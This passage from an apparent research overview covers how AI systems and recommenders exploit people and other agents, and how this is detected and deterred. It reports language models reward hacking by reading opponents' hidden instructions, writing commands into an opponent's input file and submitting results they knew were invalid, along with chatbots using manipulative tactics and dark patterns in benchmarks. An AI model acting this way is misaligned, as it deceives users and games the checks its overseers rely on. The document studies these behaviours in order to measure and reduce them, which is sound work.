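If the app's reward counted only whether she played the first song, the later change in her taste would not affect the reward, so the app would have no incentive to cause that change, whatever the numbers. If the change can affect the reward, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers. For instance, there would be no incentive if she played four more songs whichever song came first.

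A diagram shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and the designer has to know which arrows to draw. The system may also never observe the variable. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because his friends are in the pictures. Their records look identical, but the students would respond differently to an article about national politics. A recommender can affect such interests even if its designers never gave it a record of them.

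*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intention, meaning why it chose its policy, from an incentive, which exists when the best policies would benefit from controlling something. A control incentive is not bad in itself. In a diagram of a recommender by Everitt and colleagues, the user's clicks and her opinions both lie on a path from action to reward. The designers want the system to earn clicks by showing her things she likes, but not by changing her opinions.

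### Programs with a chance to cheat

People can disagree about what a product's designers wanted. Researchers can avoid some of this disagreement by building games in which they decide in advance which actions count as cheating. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* with text-based games for language models, including negotiations, auctions and battleships. Besides making moves in the game, a model could use a simulated file system, where the researchers planted shortcuts and automatically recorded when a model used one. They call using these shortcuts reward hacking, a common name for gaming the objective.

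The two-player games had two shortcuts. One was a file containing both players' private instructions, as if left there by accident. A model that read it could gain an advantage without working out its opponent's aims from play. The other was a file whose contents the program inserted into what the opponent saw on each turn. A model could try to control its opponent's behaviour directly by writing new instructions in this file.

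Twelve models played eight such games, in runs of three games each. On average, models read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% of runs and edited what the opponent saw in 3.8%. Rates varied widely between models. Five never read the instructions, while GLM-5.1 read them in 60% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro edited what the opponent saw in 31.4% of runs, and the other eleven models averaged only about 1.3%. The percentages suggest about 35 runs per model, so one run would change a model's rate by nearly three points.

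In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues told five models that their opponent was very weak, very capable or at the cutting edge. For most of the models, this changed the rate of cheating by less than one standard error, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment used only three games, with 5 to 15 runs for each combination, so it could have missed a small effect. The rate of cheating varied much more from one model to another.

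In one negotiation, each player had secret instructions for dividing two dollars. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the other player's instructions, learned that this player needed only 50 cents for a bus fare, and offered that amount. This was cheating because of how the model learned the figure. The offer itself was an ordinary move, which a skilled negotiator might have reached by asking good questions. In another run, the model wrote an instruction telling its opponent to accept any offer, even nothing.

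The results don't prove that every recorded shortcut was deliberate. The models' instructions required them to follow the rules of the game but also allowed them to use the file system, which held notes and summaries of earlier matches. A model could open the wrong file while exploring, but exploration is a less likely explanation for writing commands for the opponent.

Roth and colleagues found more evidence of intent in single-player games. Some models described a shortcut as cheating in their written reasoning and then used it. In a word-guessing game, a model that had cheated once nearly always did so again. Telling the models not to cheat made cheating less common in these games but didn't eliminate it, and models generally cheated more on harder puzzles. In one word game, Gemini rejected a bug because using it would break the rules, but kept looking for where the program stored the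 answer.

Agents also cheat outside games. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. Because the shortcuts were planted, the figure doesn't show how often agents would find one in ordinary work. In *CausalGame* (2026), the opportunity to cheat was accidental. Agents were supposed to run experiments to find out how a simulated world worked, but some got the answer from information that the software leaked. For example, one deduced the hidden trap from the name of a data field.

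### The five cases

The table is worded so that "yes" always counts in the agent's favour.

| Case | Permitted? | Serves the purpose of the objective? | Only responds? | Open? | Player no worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poker bluff | yes | yes | no | no, but expected | no |
| rock-paper-scissors bot | yes | yes | yes | partly | no |
| song suggestion | broadly | usually | not always | partly | usually |
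| reply timed to stop a user leaving | unclear | depends on whose purpose | no | the reply is, its aim may not be | probably not |
| reading hidden instructions | disputed | no | yes | no | no |

The bluff does badly on the tests that concern the opponent. The bet gives her a mistaken belief about the cards, and the bluffer wins the pot because of it, so the action earns its reward by changing her state. The bluff could have all four elements of manipulation. Players still accept it because they have agreed to a contest in which each side tries to mislead the other. They have agreed to bluffing in general, although nobody tells them which bets are bluffs.

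Reading an opponent's hidden instructions has almost the opposite result. The program predicts what the opponent will do and responds, as the rock-paper-scissors bot does, without changing the opponent. Most people would still call it cheating, because the game is a contest at inferring the other side's aims from what it says and does. A program that rewrites those instructions also fails the test of responding, because it changes the opponent.

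Whether the influence was hidden is a less useful test when the victim is another program. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) points out that nobody yet understands well what it would mean for an AI agent to be aware of an influence, or to have autonomy that another agent could undermine, so it classifies influence between agents by how it enters the target's decision. Roth and colleagues' distinction between reading and editing is also easy to apply, because it depends only on what the program did to a file.

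The rock-paper-scissors bot is the least controversial case. The player knows she is in a contest and sees every result. She may not know that the bot counts her moves, but a human opponent could count them too. Her losses are part of the game. The same kind of prediction would be more objectionable if the bot were playing for her savings and she thought it moved at random.

The timed reply shows why permission is a poor guide for products. No rule of conversation forbids the reply, and the user agreed to talk to the app, but she has just said she wants to leave. If the company measures time because it wants people to enjoy themselves, a reply that uses guilt to keep them there games the objective. If the company wants the time itself, to sell advertisements, the reply does what the company wants. The reply affects the user the same way in both cases, so the purpose test protects her only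 if it takes her own purpose into account.

She can see the reply, but perhaps not the company's reason for it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists retaining a user as an example of a hidden intent, and says that manipulation involves pursuing an undisclosed goal that the user hasn't consented to. Each reply may do little harm, since those that De Freitas and colleagues tested delayed people only briefly. Someone who judged each farewell separately might dismiss the harm, even if the total over a year was large.

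The tests of permission and purpose therefore work well for games with clear rules. For products, the tests that concern the user are more useful, but applying them requires knowing how she would have fared without the influence. This makes the song suggestion the hardest of the five cases.

### People change anyway

A company whose music app is accused of changing its listeners can reply that people's tastes are always changing, and that friends, films and other apps would have changed them too. If every change counted as manipulation, nobody could recommend anything without risking manipulating someone.

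Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence by a system as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues object with the example of a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change what the student knows and would be useless without that incentive, and she may have asked for the change.

A more moderate proposal is to compare the change with the "natural shift" that would have happened without the system. This requires a decision about what "without the system" means. Suppose dance music makes up 20% of what a listener plays, and rises to 50% after a year with the app. The app's apparent effect depends on the comparison:

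| Compared with | Share of dance music after a year | Apparent effect of the app |
|---|---|---|
| her taste at the start | 20% | +30 points |
| no music app | 35% | +15 points |
| a competitor's app | 55% | −5 points |

The figures are invented, but researchers running an actual study would also have to choose a comparison. Better data could improve each estimate without showing which comparison was fair. For political opinions, the choice is political. Some users would become more polarised without any recommender, so compared with that outcome, a service that kept them moderate would count as having changed them.

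The objection is right that change alone proves little, but that doesn't make every cause of change equally acceptable. A friend who plays her a dance track usually gains nothing if her taste shifts. The app in the earlier example gets an extra song played, so it has an incentive to favour changes that suit its catalogue, whether or not they suit her. The maths program also gains when its student changes, but that student knows what change is intended and has chosen it.

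Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want. A service could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and take their answers into account. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. We could then use their answers to judge the service without having to decide what they would have become if they hadn't used it.

Neither question is fully reliable. A service that earns money from the time she spends on it has a reason to ignore her request to spend less. When she looks back, she judges the change in her taste by the taste she has now, so a listener who asked for variety in January may be delighted in December with an app that plays only dance music.

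## How exploitation can be detected

A listener who loves a music app that plays her only dance music doesn't know what she would be listening to without it, and the company can't know either. The company can estimate the app's effect on listeners as a group, but only if it keeps the right records and serves some of them differently.

### What to record

Take the audio app that queues a sponsored show for a commuter at eight in the morning. If the log contains only minutes played, the show looks like a success. To judge whether the app exploited her, an investigator needs four entries:

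- **The prediction:** the app gave a 90% chance that she would let whatever came on run to the end.
- **The action:** it queued the sponsored show.
- **The alternatives:** the news programme was available, and the app expected her to finish that too.
- **An outcome other than the proxy objective:** when the company asked her that evening, she said she would rather have heard the news.

The first three entries show that the app passed over a programme she wanted when it expected her not to object. The fourth shows that this left her worse off, and it has to come from a measure that the company doesn't use for training. If the company later trains the app on the evening answers, those answers become a proxy objective too, and the investigator needs another measure. OpenAI's small trial of its flattering GPT-4o update had this weakness because it relied on ratings and usage, which flattery can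 raise.

### A comparison group

To find out what would have happened otherwise, the company can randomly assign some listeners to a policy that doesn't adapt to the individual, such as queueing the day's most popular programme for everyone. The assignment has to be random because people who turn personalisation off themselves probably differ from those who leave it on. Suppose the results after three months are

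| | Personalised | Same programme for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes played per day | 52 | 45 |
| Listeners glad they spent the time | 61% | 70% |

In this invented case, the proxy objective rises while listeners' own judgement gets worse, which suggests exploitation. If both had risen, the app would probably have been using its predictions to help listeners. The comparison measures all the effects of personalisation together, so to isolate the effect of the sponsored shows, the company would need a third group that gets personalised programmes without them.

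Random assignment is harder when users affect each other. If a matchmaking algorithm gives Ana an easy win to keep her playing, somebody else has to lose. If the loser is in the comparison group, fewer of that group's players stay, and the algorithm looks better than it is. To avoid this, the company would have to divide its players into separate matchmaking pools.

### How much evidence is enough

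For a game with even odds, the natural comparison is chance. Over *n* rounds, the share of wins for a player with no edge has a standard error, the typical size of its random variation, of √(0.25/*n*). A bot that wins 60% of its rounds then compares with chance as follows:

| Rounds | Bot's wins | Standard error | Bot's distance above 50% | Probability of doing as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
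| 30 | 18 | 9.1 points | 1.1 standard errors | about 18% |
| 300 | 180 | 2.9 points | 3.5 standard errors | about 0.03% |

A player who has lost 18 of 30 rounds to a bot has little reason to suspect anything, but after losing 180 of 300 she can be fairly sure that it is predicting her. Halving the bot's edge quadruples the number of rounds needed to detect it. A bot that wins 53% of the time, as SEER did, takes about 3,300 rounds to detect with the same confidence.

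In products, even a very precise average can hide the harm. If 98% of users gain 1 point and 2% lose 20, the average change is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.58

A company that looks only at this figure will conclude that the policy helps, so it has to break its results down by group. The pattern is plausible because the assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings learned to single out a group of this size.

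A learned policy can harm many users without changing the average or the spread of outcomes. Suppose half the people in the comparison group score 0 and half score 20, and the policy gives 20 to those who would have scored 0 and 0 to those who would have scored 20. The two groups then have the same average and spread, although half the policy's users score 20 points lower than they would have without it. To find these users, the company has to compare people across the two groups who were alike before the trial, for example in age, past spending or how heavily they used the product. If it checks 20 such subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, it can expect one false alarm even from a harmless policy, so it should choose the subgroups in advance or confirm any finding on new users.

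### Audits from outside

Outsiders can't assign users to groups inside a company's system, and they seldom see its predictions. They can instead create test accounts that differ in a single respect, such as the time of day they are active, and compare what the platform offers them. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) and *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), two reviews of such audits, cite studies of price discrimination on shopping sites and of video search results. Test accounts give the auditor control, but they don't show how a person would respond to what the platform offers.

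In data donation, users give researchers copies of their records or install software that collects them. The National Internet Observatory, for example, gathers web traffic through a browser extension. These records show how people really use a platform, but the volunteers may not be typical users. Researchers also can't separate what the platform caused from what the users wanted anyway, because nobody varied what the platform showed.

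A third approach is to measure how far a platform can shift what people do. *Performative Power* defines this ability as

*P* = max over *f* of the average over users *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))]

Here *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now, *z*_*f*(*u*) is what she would do if the platform took action *f*, and dist is the distance between them, such as the difference in minutes watched. The effect of any one action sets a lower bound on *P*, so an auditor doesn't need to test every action the platform could take or know what the platform is trying to achieve.

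The definition counts changes in both directions. If a new ranking made half the viewers watch ten minutes more and half watch ten minutes less, the average would stay the same, but *P* would be at least ten minutes. An experiment that compared averages would show no effect, because the same person can't be observed under both rankings at once. Measured effects can therefore be well below the platform's power.

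In the paper's theoretical model, a monopolist has the most power when it can personalise its decisions, while two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none. A platform with a high value of *P* could steer people, but an auditor needs other evidence to find out whether it does so at their expense.

### An experiment on search results

People tend to click on results near the top of a search page, so a search engine can profit by placing its own services there. In 2017 the European Commission found that Google had demoted rival price-comparison services and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The European Union's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

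Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much such changes matter without any help from Google. They built a browser extension that 85 volunteers used during their ordinary searches over five months. For each new search, the extension

1. hid the page before the volunteer could see it
2. chose at random whether to leave the results alone, swap two of the top three, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes, in some cases with a swap as well
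3. displayed the page after about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay to notice
4. recorded the position of the result that the volunteer clicked

The researchers logged 56,971 clicks and kept 45,625 after cleaning the data. Nearly all were on Google. Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one position.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
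|---|---|
| moved down one place | 44% |
| moved down two places | about 63% |
| shopping box added | 23% |
| advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| moved down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
| moved down one place, advertisements and shopping box added | 66% |

The last four rows cover only searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, 3.2% of the total, so these figures are less certain. The extension never added anything to a page, so the researchers worked out the effect of adding boxes and advertisements by comparing ordinary pages with pages where the extension had hidden them.

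Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. But Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when they replaced it, so Google's ranking reflects what people want to some extent.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical price-comparison site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, with 70% of those arriving when the site is among the top two results. If Google can divert 66% of clicks from the first position and a fifth less from the second, it controls at least 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

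The researchers contacted the volunteers personally, so the sample doesn't represent everyone who searches. Still, the Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a move of two places. The analysis also assumes that rearranging one search doesn't change how someone behaves in the next, so it can't measure gradual changes in habits. To protect privacy, the extension didn't record what people searched for or which sites they visited. The experiment therefore measures how far a search engine can redirect people, but not whether they ended up with a worse product or a higher price.

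### Testing chatbots for manipulative design

A dark pattern is a design feature that manipulates users against their own intentions. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used language models to help write 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of dark pattern in chatbots. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models, and three of those models then judged all the replies, including their own.

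| Pattern | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| sneaking | changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 79% |
| user retention | fostering a sense of friendship | 77% |
| harmful generation | producing harmful content | 55% |
| anthropomorphisation | presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| brand bias | favouring its developer's products | 29% |
| sycophancy | bending the truth to support the user's beliefs | 13% |

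The average was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. The prompts were designed to provoke these patterns, so the rates don't measure how often they occur in ordinary conversations. Some of the patterns are also debatable. In one prompt for user retention, a person who has had a terrible day asks the chatbot to be a friend for a while, and a kind reply could easily count against the chatbot. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers tested them without the hidden instructions that companies add in their products.

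To validate the judges, three people labelled 1,680 of the replies. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Overall it was between 0.70 and 0.75, depending on the judge, but it varied widely between patterns. For sycophancy, one judge agreed with people in 89% of cases but had a kappa of only 0.27, because sycophancy was so rare that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement ((0.89 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.27). Sneaking had the highest rate of any pattern, but its kappa was only 0.42 to 0.56, so that rate is among the less reliable ones. The Gemini judge also found less brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges did, which suggests favouritism.

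Newer tests go beyond yes-or-no labels and single replies. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) provides 401 examples in seven categories of harm, with safe and unsafe replies and expert annotations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), tests whole conversations. Its 809 criteria, such as whether a model avoids encouraging excessive use, come from 26 existing benchmarks. For each criterion, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model then played the user for six turns and pressed the chatbot to fail. In one scenario, a learner wants the chatbot to choose a course for her and mentions an approaching deadline when it does not immediately choose one.

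With ten recent models, this produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for good behaviour, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. The second figure is not a rate of manipulation, because the criteria also cover areas such as privacy, learning and physical health. In 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the automated judge. This is lower than the 89% agreement for sycophancy in DarkBench, but kappa was much higher, at 0.667, because chance would have produced only about 50% agreement.

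These checks show that the judges label replies much as people do, but showing that the replies influence anyone requires real users and a comparison group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About a third read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

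In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. Both versions changed people's opinions more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the health experiment, people who talked to the version not told to manipulate were less likely than people who read the cards to become more convinced of the side it argued for. Counting manipulative tactics alone can therefore be a poor measure of a system's influence. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison isolates the effect of conversation and does not show how either version compares with balanced information.

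The model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real people, so benchmarks that rely on simulated users may exaggerate how often a chatbot would manipulate people.

### How poker sites police their tables

A poker site has to protect its customers from other customers who may exploit them. Red Star Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games* bans bots and any tool that gives advice based on the current state of the game. It also forbids opponent-tracking programs from showing statistics based on the cards an opponent is known to have held, or from automatically colour-coding players as weak or experienced. Poker sites may also forbid datamining, which is watching games without playing to build a database of other people's hands. A customer may still notice that an opponent folds too often, but these rules limit how much software can help her model that opponent.

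The Gambling Commission's *RTS 16 use of third party software* requires gambling sites in the United Kingdom to tell customers whether they allow such software. A site that prohibits any of it must take measures to deter, prevent and detect its use. The regulator's guidance adds that sites should warn customers that others may be able to exploit a program that gambles for them.

Winnings alone are weak evidence of a bot. In a game with even odds, about 3 of every 10,000 honest players would finish 3.5 standard errors ahead by luck, and skilled people win more than that. A site can get better evidence by recording every decision. It could check whether an account plays at all hours, takes the same time over easy and hard decisions, or makes the same choices as a known program in hundreds of unusual situations. A tool that only displays statistics is harder to detect this way, because a person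 still makes each decision.

### Notices about personalised prices

A shopper has no such records and can't see what other people pay. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 10, 2025, gives her a small part of this information. If a company uses an algorithm and her personal data to set a price, it must display this notice near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The data might include her location, income or previous purchases (Insurance Journal, *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect*, 2025).

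The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged New York's algorithmic pricing law as a violation of free speech. This delayed the law's start, but a federal court rejected the challenge, according to Olshan's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is Now in Effect*. Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026) describes the act as the first of its kind to be enacted and notes that several other places have proposed controls on algorithmic pricing.

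The law has several gaps. It exempts insurers, many financial firms, and taxi and ride services that use location only to calculate a fare from distance and time. Discounts for existing subscribers can also be exempt. Duane Morris' *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026) distinguishes prices based on general conditions, such as demand or stock levels, from the personalised pricing that the law covers. The law also doesn't cover recommendations, so a shop that uses the same data to decide which products a customer sees first, but charges everyone the same, doesn't have to display the notice.

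Even where the notice appears, it doesn't show what the algorithm predicted about the shopper or whether she is paying more or less than others. She would need to know what the shop would have charged without her data to tell whether it had exploited her or given her a discount.

### Whether a warning changes what people do

In theory, a warning can defeat a prediction if it is specific enough. For example, a matching-pennies player who learns that the bot expects heads will show tails. A notice that an algorithm has used someone's data is too vague to act on in this way.

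The evidence on notices is indirect and not very encouraging. In an experiment by Griessinger and colleagues, only some players adjusted to the program they faced, despite a warning. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognised manipulative design said that it still influenced them. Neither finding comes from a test of notices in a real shop or app.

A direct test would give all shoppers personalised prices, show the notice to a random half, and compare what each half buys and how often they look for a better price elsewhere. It should run for more than a few days, because people may react to the message at first and then stop noticing it. For a similar reason, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discarded each volunteer's first four days of clicks in their search experiment, in case knowing about the study had changed how people behaved.

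## How exploitation can be made unprofitable

A company that discovers its audio app is exploiting commuters may leave the app as it is, because the sponsored shows make money. The threat of punishment changes this only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

probability of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a sponsored show earns the company 2, and 5% of such cases are detected. To make this unprofitable, the penalty has to exceed 2/0.05 = 40, or twenty times the gain. If only 1% of cases are detected, the penalty has to exceed 200. If detection stays at 5% but the gain is 200, the penalty has to exceed 4,000.

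Penalties of that size may not be available. A poker site can close a cheat's account and keep the balance, but he loses little if he has already withdrawn his winnings and can open another account.

Subtle exploitation can also earn more before anyone notices it. At a stake of 1 per round, a bot that wins 60% of rounds takes about 300 rounds to detect and is ahead by about 60 at that point. A bot that wins 53% of rounds earns less per round but takes about 3,300 rounds to detect, so it is ahead by about 200. A penalty of 100 on detection would leave the first bot's owner with a loss and the second's with a profit.

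Because of these limits, designers and regulators also try to shrink the gain itself or make it more expensive to obtain.

### Penalties during training

A developer can apply a penalty to every recommendation a system makes in training, so deterrence doesn't depend on detecting exploitation. The hard part is deciding what to penalise. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) penalised changes in users' tastes.

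Their method first trains a model on past records to predict how users' tastes will develop under a new recommender. It then trains the recommender on users simulated by this model. Each time a simulated user picks an item, the method values it by the user's current tastes, by her initial tastes, and by the tastes she would have developed if the service had shown her items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The training score is the sum of these three values.

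Suppose an app has given a listener a taste for dance music. A dance track is now worth 5 to her, but it would be worth 1 by her original tastes and 2 by the tastes she would have developed by listening to random music, for a total of 8. A ballad worth 4 by each of the three standards totals 12. A system trained only on engagement would choose the dance track, and one trained on the sum would choose the ballad.

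The researchers tested this on simulated users, comparing recommenders that consider only the next choice with recommenders that plan ahead:

| Recommender | Engagement (value by current tastes) | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
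| next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead produced the most engagement, but users ended up with items they would originally have found worthless. With the penalty, the planning system kept users much closer to their original tastes, and engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. The rise in the sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised systems were optimised for that sum.

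These figures come from systems trained on the simulated users themselves. A real company would have to train its system on a learned model of users. A penalised system trained that way scored nearly as well, with a sum of 15.52. The learned model still ranked the penalised and unpenalised systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so a company that relied on it would have badly underestimated the harm.

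By design, some tastes made the simulated users more predictable, which gave the recommender an incentive to manipulate them. The incentive may be weaker with real users, and their tastes may change in ways that are harder to learn.

### Giving no credit for changing the user

A penalty on changed tastes also applies to harmless changes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes leaving an action's effect on the user's tastes out of the calculation, so that a system gains nothing by changing them. The designer first chooses a default action and estimates how the user's tastes would develop after it. The system then scores every possible action as if the user's tastes had developed that way.

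In the earlier example of a control incentive, the music app opened with a dance track instead of a ballad only because the dance track changed the listener's taste. If the ballad is the default action, the app must score the dance track as if her taste had stayed the same. The dance track's score then falls from 5.7 to 4.7, below the ballad's 4.9, so the app plays the ballad.

This differs from telling the app to keep her taste constant. If a friend gets her interested in dance music, the app can still play more of it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent that gets no credit for moving him takes the long path, but if he falls in for some other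 reason, it takes the short one.

The researchers also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster. Three versions of the method slowed the change without noticeably reducing accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. The service could still build users' loyalty by making good recommendations, since the researchers had not excluded that path.

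The simulated users' interests still drifted when the service recommended articles at random, because users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing an incentive therefore protects people only if the system's unintended effects on them are mostly harmless. A system with no incentive to radicalise someone may still do so if the articles that interest her most happen to be radicalising.

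The method also requires estimating what a person's tastes would have been after a different action. Experiments alone can't provide this estimate over more than one step, so designers need further assumptions or a simulation.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of chat assistants commonly penalise a model for changing while it is trained on ratings. They keep a copy from before this training, called the reference model, and subtract more points the less the new model's replies resemble the copy's.

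Suppose 1% of the reference model's replies are manipulative, and raters give these replies 5 points more than honest ones. If *q* is the share of manipulative replies after training and β is the strength of the penalty, training maximises

5*q* − β × [*q* ln(*q*/0.01) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/0.99)]

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is zero when *q* is still 1% and grows as *q* moves away. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share for the model:

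*q*/(1 − *q*) = (0.01/0.99) × *e*^(5/β)

| Penalty strength β | Manipulative replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 7 | 2% |

The penalty works without anyone recognising manipulation, so it also limits improvements. A helpful kind of reply that started at 1% with the same 5-point advantage would also reach only 11% at strength 2.

It also does little about faults the reference model already has. If half of its replies are flattering and flattery earns 1 extra point, the share rises to 73% at strength 1 and 62% at strength 2. The protection weakens if the company replaces the reference with the latest model after each update. At strength 2, the share of manipulative replies in the first example would then rise from 1% to 11% after one update, 60% after two and 95% after three.

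### Making weaknesses expensive to find

An attacker needs time and computing power to find a weakness in a program before exploiting it. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against simulated robots that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. The attackers needed only 3% as much training as their victims. In a game about blocking the other robot's way, one attacker won by falling over and curling into a ball, which disrupted its opponent's behaviour. Training the victim against a particular attacker protected it from that attacker, but a newly trained one could still beat it.

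In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained an agent against many opponents at once. The opponents had the same design but different random starting points, and the agent and its opponents took turns learning to beat each other. The researchers then froze the agent, trained new attackers against it and measured how much training the attackers needed to win more often than the agent.

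One study used two small games to test whether training against many opponents makes an agent harder to exploit. In one of them, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. Agents that had trained against themselves for 25 million steps lost, on average, to attackers that had trained for fewer than 15 million. Attackers needed almost twice as much training to beat an agent that had trained against 80 opponents.

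In Simple Push, one player has to work out which of two landmarks is the real target by watching the other player, who knows. Attackers could beat agents only after the researchers added a channel for meaningless signals, which a good player would ignore. When the victim was trained against just two opponents, attackers needed at least as much training as the victim, and adding more opponents brought little further benefit.

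Because this defence also requires training 80 opponents, the defender in Laser Tag used 81 times as much computing as ordinary self-play, while the computing needed for the attack only about doubled. Attackers that kept training also eventually overtook the defended agents. Czempin and Gleave argue that the defence can still be worthwhile if the defender has far more computing power than its likely attackers, or can limit how often outsiders practise against its agent.

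The doubled effort also has to be compared with everything the attacker stands to win. An attacker only has to find a weakness once to use it in every later game, so the defence works best if the owner also updates the agent regularly. The experiments used only one kind of attack, and it isn't known how many opponents the defence would need in a more complex game.

### Limits on data

A rule can reduce the gain from exploitation by limiting what the exploiter knows. Suppose a matching-pennies player shows heads on 60% of rounds, and the opposing bot must delete its records after a set number of rounds. The bot predicts whichever side appears more often in its records and guesses at random if the two sides are tied.

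| Rounds the bot may remember | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| no limit | 0.20 |

Even a strict data limit leaves the bot with some profit, and the bot can exploit a player who always shows heads by remembering a single round. Data limits therefore protect people with weak or complicated habits much better than people with obvious ones, such as the commuter, whose routine an app could learn in a week.

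Restricting the type of data may work better than restricting the amount. If the assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings had been unable to single out susceptible users, harmful replies would have lowered its ratings instead of raising them. But a user's own messages may show that she is susceptible. Deleting her background information would also make the assistant less useful, because it could no longer adapt its answers to what she already knows.

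Some poker sites hide players' names or change them between sessions, which limits the data opponents can collect on each player. Suppose most people fold to a certain bet half the time, but one player folds 60% of the time. After 25 of these decisions, the standard error of his folding rate is 10 percentage points, so his opponents can't distinguish the habit from luck. After 2,500 decisions, the standard error is 1 point, and the habit is obvious. If his name changes every session, opponents have to keep starting their count again.

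This also prevents honest customers from recognising a cheat. A player who suspects two accounts are working together can't check whether the same two people keep turning up at her tables, so she has to rely on the site to investigate. Players also can't get to know a regular opponent's style, which some enjoy.

### Removing the reward for speed

In financial markets, a trader can profit from predicting what slower traders are about to do. Suppose a dealer is offering a share for 100 when news raises its value to 101. The dealer will soon withdraw the offer, but a trader whose computer is a thousandth of a second faster can buy the share first and gain 1. The dealer can protect herself by charging everyone slightly more, which passes her losses on to ordinary investors.

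A batch auction removes most of this gain. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price. The dealer has time to withdraw the offer unless the news arrives in the last thousandth of a second, which happens in about 1% of cases. Even then, several fast traders may bid for the same share and push its price towards 101. The expected gain from being slightly faster therefore falls from 1 to at most 0.01.

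Investors have to wait a moment for their trades, which hardly matters to someone saving for retirement. It matters more to a firm that needs to buy in one market and sell in another at the same time, because it can't be sure of the first trade before it makes the second.

### Users who pretend to have a habit

Users can also make predictions less profitable by acting in misleading ways. A viewer who holds back clicks to shape her feed does this in a small way. People can use the same tactic against systems designed to help them.

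Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, study a public authority that pays people to travel in ways that pollute less. To avoid wasting money, it offers more to people who need more persuasion. Someone who would cycle anyway can therefore get paid more by pretending to be a committed driver.

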